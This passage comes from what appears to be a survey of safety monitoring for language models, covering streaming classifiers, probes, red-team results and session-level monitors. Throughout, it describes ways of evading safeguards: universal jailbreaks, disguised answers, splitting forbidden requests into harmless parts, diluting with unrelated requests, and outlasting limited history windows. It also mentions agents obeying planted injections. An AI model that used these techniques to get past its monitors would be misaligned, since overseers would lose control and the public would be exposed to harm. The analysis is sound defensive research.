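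*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a monitor that forecasts where the answer is heading. This lets it stop an answer before any harmful text appears, but a wrong forecast can make it stop an answer that would have been harmless. The monitor in *Kelp* (2025) learns from labels for whole answers, so large models don't have to label each token. In its developers' own comparison, it had higher F1 scores than Qwen3Guard-Stream in most cases. This suggests that token-level labels are not essential, provided the training method accounts for harmful answers that begin harmlessly.

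### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more than other companies about checking answers while they are being written. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. They worried most about these jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make, say, a chemical weapon.

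The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, together with harmful and harmless answers. Software then creates more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreak styles, while another model generates new attacks. Anthropic adds a large pool of ordinary, harmless text and trains the classifiers on all of it. To change the policy, the company can rewrite the rules and generate new examples. As with Uber's guardrail, the list of permitted content keeps the classifiers from blocking too many legitimate requests.

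The system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. At every token, the answer classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the service stopped the stream if the estimate passed a threshold. Each classifier was a language model, so running them noticeably increased the computation needed for every answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of them got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was not usable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

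Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version on a constitution for chemical weapons. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this first generation cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but that a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against it.

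### Why the prompt and the answer belong together

The answer classifier in this system did not receive the prompt, although the meaning of an answer often depends on the question. "Double the amount and leave it for an hour" might be advice about bread dough or about something dangerous. An attacker can exploit this by getting the model to write an answer that looks innocent by itself. Conversely, a prompt can be hard to interpret until the model begins to respond.

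Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. They found that their existing prompt classifier could do this without special training. Disguise is still possible, but it now has to get past a classifier that has both the prompt and the answer.

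Disguises also have a drawback for the attacker, because they can make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

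The exchange classifier used a larger model than the old answer classifier, and the whole system needed about 50% more compute than its predecessor. To reduce this, the team first tried a cascade of two exchange classifiers. A model about a third of the size read all traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to a larger one. The team then replaced the small classifier with something that needed much less compute.

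### A probe inside the model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's own internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to choosing each token. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds only a weighted sum. At token t, it calculates

z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here a_t is the list of activations, and the list of weights w and the constant b are learned in training. The raw score z_t can be any number, and the second line converts it into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 corresponds to 50%, and −4 to about 2%.

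Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so training uses the average of the last 16:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16

Averaging the probe's scores over a stretch of tokens makes a single odd token unlikely to trigger a flag, while a harmful passage raises the average for as long as it lasts. Much shorter or longer stretches worked less well in tests. In operation, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it only has to store one number between tokens.

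The remaining problem is that a harmful answer can begin harmlessly. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one becomes harmful. Because the training labels apply to whole answers, that paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one answer and "harmless" in the other. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the paragraph.

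The solution is to give the tokens unequal weights in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss = Σ v_t × error_t

v_t = e^(m_t ÷ τ) ÷ Σ e^(m_s ÷ τ)

The error at each token is large when the probe gives a low probability to the answer's correct label. The second sum runs over all the tokens s that count towards the loss, so the weights v_t add up to 1. This formula, a softmax, gives most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly it favors those tokens.

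If an answer has only three scored positions, with averages of −4, −4 and +3, the softmax gives the last position 99.8% of the weight. The table compares the loss under equal weights and softmax weights, both when the answer is actually harmful and when it is not.

| Correct label of the answer | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (innocent start, harmful end) | 2.69 | 0.06 |
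| Harmless (the high score is a mistake) | 1.03 | 3.04 |

Softmax weights nearly eliminate the large loss that the probe incurs under equal weights for correctly treating the beginning of a harmful answer as harmless. They also triple the loss from a single confident mistake in a harmless answer, which suits streaming because one false flag is enough to cut off the rest of the answer.

In an offline test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. This was better than the small classifier from the earlier cascade and nearly as good as the large one. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason not to use it alone to refuse requests.

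In the January 2026 design, the probe follows every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, built on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. During a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5%. For these exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

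For example, a probe score of +2 and a classifier score of −3 give a final score of −0.25, or a 44% probability of harm. The combination works better than either part because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two ordinary classifiers would. As in the cascade that Koutidis and colleagues tested, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

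### What the cascade saves

The savings follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose that the large classifier costs 3 units per exchange, the small one costs 1 and the probe costs practically nothing. For 1,000 exchanges:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Large classifier reads everything | 1,000 × 3 | 3,000 |
| Small classifier, 10% escalated | 1,000 × 1 + 100 × 3 | 1,300 |
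| Probe, 5.5% escalated | 55 × 3 | 165 |

In the middle row, the small classifier accounts for 77% of the computation because it runs on everything, even though each check is small. Making the second stage more efficient would therefore save little. Replacing the first stage with a probe cuts the total by a factor of 7.9, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

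The probe cascade in this example needs about one-eighteenth of the computing required to run the large classifier on all traffic. The published reduction is 40-fold, but that includes savings from newer models and more efficient software, and it is measured against the exchange classifier, which needs the most computing of any system in the series. Against the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the cascade needs roughly 1% of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computing, since the second classifier would still need the same amount.

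### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic paid red-teamers to find weaknesses in each of the four designs by attacking it. It counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one method got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. An answer was useful if language models scored it as having at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
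|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The rate for the exchange classifier is less than half the rate for separate classifiers. Anthropic presents this as a halving of successful attacks, but the counts are too small to establish that. If the two systems were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being found in the exchange classifier, because it received 24.5% of the two systems' combined queries. The chance of finding two or fewer there would be about 25%. The same calculation for the probe cascade, with one vulnerability against 13, gives about 15%.

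The evidence looks stronger when the three designs that judge whole exchanges are pooled. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. Even that figure overstates the certainty, because it treats the queries as independent when one person may use thousands of them to refine a single attack. The conditions also changed between rounds. The designs protected different models, and for the last two Anthropic replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the attackers sample questions with the scoring criteria. Some of these changes made attacks easier, which counts in favour of the later systems.

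The most severe attacks show the same pattern. Against separate classifiers, four jailbreaks drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. None did so against the probe cascade in about 1,700 hours of attempts. However, experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so failure to find one in a paid contest is weak evidence that none exists.

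The probe cascade appears to use far less compute than the older systems and is probably at least as robust. All the target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't include recall for fraud, self-harm, abuse or cyberattacks, where harmful and harmless text may be harder to separate.

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the improvement because the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model, measured on conversations with a classifier for chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of queries refused a year later, on traffic to another model. In the team's own comparison, separate classifiers refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the probe cascade refused about a third less than they did, though slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% also includes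 any correct refusals, so it is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Even at that rate, most flags can be wrong if real attacks are rare enough, as the earlier example with 10 million conversations showed.

### Probes at Google

Google has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but only in prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose this field because attackers' requests closely resemble those from people who defend computer systems. Their cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe alone classifies cases with very low or very high scores, and a language model classifies the rest. This combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

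Their main difficulty was prompt length. A basic probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so 20 harmful tokens in a prompt of 20,000 contribute only a thousandth of the result. Training on long prompts would have helped, but it would have cost more than ten times as much. Instead, they changed how the probe combines its scores. One version computes a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage. Anthropic's 16-token average has a similar effect, but its offline tests cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about longer ones.

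The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence and that conversations with several turns remain a problem.

### Stricter thresholds in 2026

A refusal rate of 0.05% depends partly on where the developer sets the threshold. When Anthropic launched the more capable Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries because its tests suggested that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When a classifier raises a flag, the service passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. After a false positive, the user therefore usually still gets an answer, but one of somewhat lower quality.

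Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, the classifiers are supposed to block malware development and, for now, professional penetration testing. Anthropic says they also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, so that they miss fewer dangerous requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called the filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other frontier model.

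In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier generally still triggers on harmful content, but it gives no recall figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier misses more harmful content than the old one. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but says the classifier triggers more often than with Opus 5.

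Classifiers also need updating when someone finds a way past them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic updated Fable 5's cyber classifier after a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls, and that the new version blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only a known attack, which is easier to block than attackers who are free to try something else.

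None of these measurements covers traffic that never reaches a classifier. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months on a contractor channel that carried 133 million exchanges.

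## Tracking risk through one conversation

The monitors described so far evaluate one message or one exchange, but a conversation can be harmful even if every exchange in it follows the rules. Session-aware monitoring is meant to detect these conversations. A monitor can reread the whole history at every turn, keep a running score, or keep a structured record of facts, such as which files an agent has opened and which requests the model has refused.

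### How permissible requests add up

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a forbidden text w as a combination of parts:

w = S(e_1, e_2, …, e_n)

The e's are the parts, and S is the structure that combines them. Every part can be permissible even though w is not. The paper's example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Its individual functions, such as encrypting a file, also have ordinary uses, so a filter that checks each function separately is right to approve it, and a more accurate filter would do the same.

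In principle, a user can always request a forbidden text in pieces, because any text can be broken into letters and a model that could not print letters would be useless. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system allows only two different answers. A user can let one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, then ask for the text one bit at a time. This works only if no prompt check blocks the instructions for this encoding.

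The argument includes no estimate of how often such attacks succeed. The user has to know the structure S and which parts to request, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a strong assumption. For example, someone who requests a text letter by letter must already know the text. Splitting a request is most useful to someone who understands the plan but cannot produce the parts, although the model may also help with the plan.

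Pictures can combine in the same way. In a Nazi picture book from 1936, one picture shows a prosperous couple consulting a Jewish lawyer. In the next, the couple is poor and the lawyer is rich. Each scene is fairly ordinary, but together they amount to an antisemitic accusation. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, tested whether current image generators would produce such stories. They adapted 55 hateful stories from posts on the message board 4chan into sequences of two to five prompts, each describing an ordinary-looking scene. They ran every sequence in two languages and three visual styles on five models, three times each, for 4,950 attempts in total.

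Only 2.2% to 6.2% of attempts failed to produce every picture. Human annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories hateful, depending on the model. The two models with the lowest rates often garbled Chinese lettering inside the pictures, which destroyed the intended message, so their lower rates did not mean they were safer.

### Long conversations and the model's own training

A model's safety training is supposed to be the first defence against a conversation that gradually becomes harmful, but it can weaken as the conversation gets longer. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over a long exchange. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal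 intent but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

The article covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with a teenager who died. A monitor that judges each message separately does not count mentions across messages. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI announced changes intended to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time.

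Agents that work alone for a long time raise a similar concern. In 2026, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model designed for very long autonomous runs, and monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

### Checking every message separately

The simplest way to monitor a session is to score each message separately and flag the session if any score reaches the threshold. This causes more false alarms as conversations get longer. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one flag in a harmless session of 50 messages is

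1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 4.9%

To keep the false-flag rate for such sessions at 0.1%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.002% per message, or one in 50,000. In practice, someone writing a crime novel may trigger the monitor repeatedly, while most users never do. Fewer than 4.9% of sessions would then contain a false flag, but a few people would get most of the false flags.

A higher message threshold reduces false alarms but misses more conversations in which the risk is spread across several low-scoring messages. In the following illustration, five messages score between 0.3 and 0.5, and the message threshold is 0.7.

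| Turn | Message score | Average so far | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

No message reaches 0.7, so the average of the scores cannot reach it either. If the highest of n scores is M, the scores add up to at most n × M, so their average is at most M. The same is true of a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) calls this limit the "weighted-average ceiling".

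An operator could use a lower threshold for the average, and 0.4 would catch this conversation at the fourth turn. But averaging would dilute the score of a single dangerous message, as it diluted short harmful passages in Google's basic probe.

### Carrying a running score

The last column of the table uses a different rule:

S = max(0, previous S + score − 0.25)

The 0.25 is a baseline, roughly the score an ordinary message would get. Messages that score above it raise the sum, and those that score below it lower the sum. With a session threshold of 0.8, the monitor raises a flag at the fifth turn. It only has to store one number between messages, so the overhead is negligible however long the conversation gets.

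The rule never lets the sum fall below zero. Otherwise, 20 harmless messages each scoring 0.05 would reduce it to −4, and a user could then send a long series of suspicious messages before the sum became positive again.

This protection is partial because harmless messages can still offset earlier suspicious ones. If the user in the example sent a message with a score of 0.05 after each of the first four, the sum would peak at 0.30 and the monitor would miss the conversation. A smaller baseline would make such misses less likely but cause more false alarms in long conversations. Suppose a nurse's questions about overdoses have an average score of 0.27. Each adds 0.02 on average, so the nurse would reach the session threshold after about 40 messages without asking anything improper.

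Statisticians call this kind of running sum CUSUM (cumulative sum) and have used it since the 1950s to detect gradual changes in a process. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to attacks spread over several messages. It first converts each risk score r into log-odds, ln(r ÷ (1 − r)), which gives more weight to differences near certainty. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the log-odds, compared with 0.36 for a rise from 0.50 to 0.59. The baseline is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. When the sum is just below its threshold, the system runs a further check, much like a cascade.

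*SafeDream* cites a 1986 proof that CUSUM detects a change with the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes independent observations whose distributions before and after the change are known. Messages in a conversation depend on one another, and an attacker can choose them with the monitor in mind. The proof is therefore a good reason to try CUSUM on conversations, but it does not guarantee that the method works well on them.

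*Peak + Accumulation* instead adds up the highest risk score so far, how persistently risk appears, and how many different categories of risk appear. The highest score counts in full, so harmless messages cannot dilute it. The method caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. This is good for a method that relies on a library of text patterns. But if only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, about one flag in 1,300 would be correct. The method would therefore be better for selecting conversations for a second check than for blocking them.

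A running score also fails to flag a split request if the monitor scores each part like an ordinary question, because the sum stays near zero. The monitor has to read the text of the parts to connect them.

### Rereading the whole conversation

A monitor that rereads the history can combine an early request with a later one even if neither raised suspicion. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues built such a monitor to detect decomposition, along with a dataset of harmful agent tasks split into harmless-looking steps. Their monitor judges all the requests so far each time a new one arrives. They found that inserting unrelated harmless requests made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

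*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) turned that dataset into complete agent runs and tested monitors given different amounts of context. The harmful tasks had three to thirteen steps. A language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the results of its tools. The benchmark also includes prompt injection, where the agent obeys the planted instruction in some runs and refuses it in others.

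The table gives the AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Recall is the largest share of harmful runs each monitor caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | AUC, prompt injection |
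|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 |
| The full history | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 |
| The full history | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 |
| Relevant quotations from the history | The quoted passages | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 |

The first and third rows are the fairest test of whether history helps, because both monitors judge the agent's action. Adding the history reduced the share of missed decomposition attacks from 21.6% to 5.7%. The monitor in the second row did slightly better on decomposition but failed on prompt injection. The harmless runs in the prompt injection test also contained the planted instruction, but the agent had refused it. A monitor that reacts to malicious text anywhere in the history can't distinguish these runs from the ones in which the agent obeyed.

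A monitor given more context can therefore perform worse if it is instructed to assess the wrong thing. On almost every model Pramod and colleagues tried, the second monitor also gave a score of 8.0 or more out of 10 to the message in which the agent declined a harmful request.

The recall figures are less impressive given the permitted false-positive rate of 10%, which would produce a million false flags on ten million harmless conversations. The conversations were also synthetic, and in this comparison the same model wrote and judged them, though Pramod and colleagues repeated their core tests with other models. The benchmark also checks whether the first flag comes at a useful moment, and the monitors did much worse on this.

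Rereading also works well for the hateful picture stories. Leng and colleagues gave a general model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, all the prompts so far and asked it to stop the session if they revealed hateful intent. It stopped 107 of 110 hateful sequences before the story was complete and wrongly stopped two of 110 harmless ones. When the user supplied the first picture, which the monitor also had to interpret, recall fell to 92.6%, with no false alarms in 990 harmless cases.

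Giving a classifier all the finished pictures was much less effective than giving it the prompts. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 7.3% of the hateful stories, and the best dedicated safety tool, Q16, flagged 34.9%. The same Gemini model flagged only 67.5% when it received the pictures instead of the prompts. It had the complete story in both cases, so access to the whole session isn't enough by itself. The prompts were probably easier to judge because they stated the characters' actions and words in text.

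The 97.3% recall was measured on a small sample of sequences that the researchers wrote. Two false alarms in 110 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%. The harmless versions were deliberately similar to the hateful ones, which makes the test harder in one respect. But in the one pair printed in full, the hateful version ends with an openly dehumanising remark and the harmless version with a comment about hiking, so part of the evidence in that case was in a single prompt.

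### The cost of a long history

The computation needed to reread a conversation grows quickly with its length, because standard language models compare every token with every other token. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 24 turns of 256 tokens each, where a turn is one message from the user or the model. Processing the combined 6,144 tokens requires about 37.7 million comparisons in every layer of the model. Processing the turns separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million.

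The researchers, from the security company Zscaler, therefore built a detector with two levels. A small language model processes each turn separately and summarizes it as a list of 768 numbers. A second, smaller network compares the summaries in order and can also refer back to individual words, so it can connect an early message with a late one without comparing all the words in both.

On 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 score of 0.9394, with recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, had recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters that received only the last four turns had recall of 36.2%.

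Hu and colleagues also replaced the second network with a plain average of the turns' summaries, and recall fell to 75.56%. Averaging summaries has a similar practical problem to averaging risk scores, because a few revealing turns have little effect on the average of a long conversation. However, the ceiling described above does not strictly apply here, because it concerns averaged risk scores.

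The comparison with Claude gives Zscaler's detector an advantage. The researchers trained it on 98,626 labelled conversations, and many of the harmless ones came from the same public collections as those in the test. They removed duplicates, but the training and test material was still similar. The overall score is also a poor measure of how well the detector catches decomposition, which made up only about 4% of the attacks in the training data. Most of the others used techniques such as adopting a persona or rewording a refused request.

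Attacks made up 41.7% of the test conversations. If they made up one in 100,000, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, about one in 3,000 flags would be correct.

Limiting the history creates another gap. The detector keeps only the last 24 turns and the first 256 tokens of each, while the longest conversation in the test had 102 turns. If a user obtains one part of a harmful plan at the beginning and another much later, the detector may no longer have the first part. An attacker could exploit this by continuing to talk. A running score or a stored fact can last the whole session with little overhead, but the system then retains only what its designers chose to store.

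### Recording what an agent has done

Structured state suits agents because many of their actions can be recorded as clear facts. For example, an agent may be allowed both to read a customer file and to send data to an outside address. If the monitor has recorded that the agent read the file, it can flag a later attempt to send data out, even if the two actions are far apart in the conversation.

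*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's planned tool calls before the agent carries them out. Fixed rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and suspicious addresses. Over a session, the monitor also records which sensitive items the agent has exposed, which permissions it has accumulated, how many unsafe attempts it has made and how much it has spent.

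In a test of 120 sessions, 95 involved danger that came from a series of steps, such as gradually gaining permissions or moving sensitive data out. With the session record, the monitor caught all 95 critical steps and raised no false alarms in the 25 legitimate sessions. It caught none of the critical steps without the record.

This shows that the missing record caused the failures, but 100% is not a realistic estimate of recall. The researchers wrote the sessions themselves, and the attack types closely match the facts the monitor records, so rules designed for those patterns should detect them. The 25 legitimate sessions are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate, which could be as high as about 13%. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the session record on real agent runs.

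When the monitor finds a problem in the session record, it asks the user to confirm the action. This can work well if a planted instruction has misled the agent, because an honest user can refuse. It does little if the user planned the attack, because they can approve the action.

Recorded actions also reveal little about intent. The researchers tested the monitor without a session record on 352 tasks in which harmful and harmless examples often used the same tools. They gave it the planned tools but not the user's request. It flagged 70.5% of the harmful tasks and about 68% of the harmless ones (calculated from its precision), so it barely distinguished between them.

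When the danger shows in the tool calls, this approach is much faster than using a language model as a judge. The basic monitor took a median of 0.205 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4o took about 1,200 milliseconds. An operator could therefore check every planned action with the monitor and use a language model only for cases that depend on the meaning of the request.

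### Measuring where a conversation is heading

Ordinary chats have no tool calls to record, so a monitor has to extract its facts from the text. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, use the name Conversational Risk Accumulation for danger that builds up over several acceptable turns. Their framework tracks three signals:

- Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its original subject.
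- Disclosure measures how much sensitive information the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place.
- Compliance measures whether the model is refusing less often than before.

The simplest version combines them with fixed weights:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance

The researchers generated 1,200 sessions, half of them harmful and half harmless, with matching topics across the two groups. Every session had eight user messages, so a detector could not succeed by measuring length. In an older collection they examined, every gradual attack had three user messages and every other session had one, so counting messages separated the two groups perfectly.

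The weighted score performed poorly on the 240 sessions reserved for testing. Its AUC was 0.598, and at the threshold set for 90% recall it flagged two-thirds of the harmless sessions. One reason was that some harmless sessions discussed famous people such as Marie Curie. The software recognised many of the names and places in these sessions, so it counted more disclosure there than in attacks on fictional people.

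Innocent changes of subject caused an even clearer failure. Mishra and colleagues compared 750 human-written attacks with 132 real, harmless chats of the same length. The weighted score had an AUC of 0.083, which means the harmless chats nearly always scored higher than the attacks. People often change subject in ordinary chats, while an attacker may stay on one subject throughout. Drift may still be useful in a narrow-purpose tutoring or banking assistant, but it is a poor warning sign in a general chatbot.

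A small neural network that learned to combine the signals over time did much better, with an AUC of 0.993. But the researchers had generated the sessions from a limited set of templates, and the network had partly learned the templates' wording. When they paraphrased the templates and repeated the training and testing, the AUC fell to 0.829. Another version, trained to ignore which type of attack it was processing, had an AUC of 0.919 in both tests.

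Neither version dealt reliably with new types of attack. When the researchers left split requests out of the original training data and tested the first network on them, its AUC was 0.447, slightly worse than chance. The AUC was zero for attacks that gather personal information piece by piece. Training on more types of attack improved the average AUC but left several types near or below chance.

Thresholds also transferred badly to real conversations. The first network ranked human-written attacks above harmless chats fairly well, with an AUC of 0.919, but at the threshold set using synthetic sessions it caught only 20.7% of those attacks. In a separate test of the second version, a threshold of 0.476 flagged all 1,000 harmless chats in a sample, while 0.492 flagged none. An operator would need to set the threshold using its own traffic.

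GPT-4o-mini, a general model, separated the synthetic sessions perfectly when it read the full transcripts, both before and after the paraphrasing. The transcripts therefore contained enough evidence to separate the sessions, and the three signals lost some of it. Mishra and colleagues consider this kind of judge too expensive to use at scale, but they estimate that it costs about $0.0003 per session, so checking ten million sessions once each would cost about $3,000. The delay of one to three seconds and the need to send private conversations to another company are stronger objections.

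The three signals do not save much computing time either. Calculating them took 73 milliseconds per turn in a session with eight user messages but 1,743 milliseconds in one with 128, because the software recalculated them over the growing history. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 processed a complete eight-message session in 84 milliseconds. Its AUC was 0.996 on the synthetic sessions but fell to 0.695 on the human-written attacks.

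## Linking separate conversations and accounts

A session monitor resets its running score to zero and clears its record of facts when a session ends. A user can therefore get one part of a harmful plan on Monday, keep the answer, and ask for the next part in a new conversation on Thursday, when the monitor has no record of the first request.

An agent usually starts each session with an empty context, but the files it wrote and the database rows it changed in earlier sessions remain. Azarafrooz (2026) points out in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that these often carry no record of their origin. If an agent rewords a confidential value in a weekly summary, a later session can send out the summary with nothing to connect it to the protected source.

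The simplest remedy is to keep every message from every session and have a language model read them all. Azarafrooz tested this on two sets of 54 scenarios. In the first set, a lot of other material surrounded the attacks. The second included 12 attacks that software had reworded until no single session looked harmful, while leaving the links between sessions intact. From the first set to the second, a monitor that judged each session separately lost about half its recall, and so did a model that received the full log, although the log fitted easily into what it could read at once. The only monitor whose recall held up kept a ranked list of at most 50 messages and passed those to the same model.

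More history is therefore not always better. Rereading everything worked well in the agent runs that Pramod and colleagues tested, but those had only three to thirteen steps. A full log also creates a new weakness, because messages that are harmless in their own sessions can combine in the log into an instruction to the monitor. Azarafrooz describes the results as a first look at the pattern, since the test was small and used one family of models with unpolished prompts.

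When a small memory keeps reordering its contents, checking it takes more compute because the model can't reuse its stored computation. Azarafrooz's overall score for a monitor gives 30% of the weight to how stable this order is. The harder problem is deciding what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic had to make that decision in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing software or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The individual requests can be identical, so even a better classifier for single exchanges could not tell the two uses apart.

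The company's answer was hierarchical summarization, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe as an addition to ordinary classifiers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each exchange in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
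2. The model receives hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use and its possible harms.
3. It assigns the report to a harm tier, using written guidance with examples for each tier. The tiers determine which reports go to human reviewers.
4. The report cites representative exchanges, so that a reviewer can check its conclusions against the original text.

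Summarizing each exchange first makes it possible to review them all together. For example, 300 exchanges of 100,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens, far more than current models can read at once, while 300-token summaries of them come to 90,000, which fits. A classifier compresses each exchange even further, to a single score, but 300 low scores for "click this button" would not reveal a click farm. The summaries keep that evidence because they describe what the user was doing.

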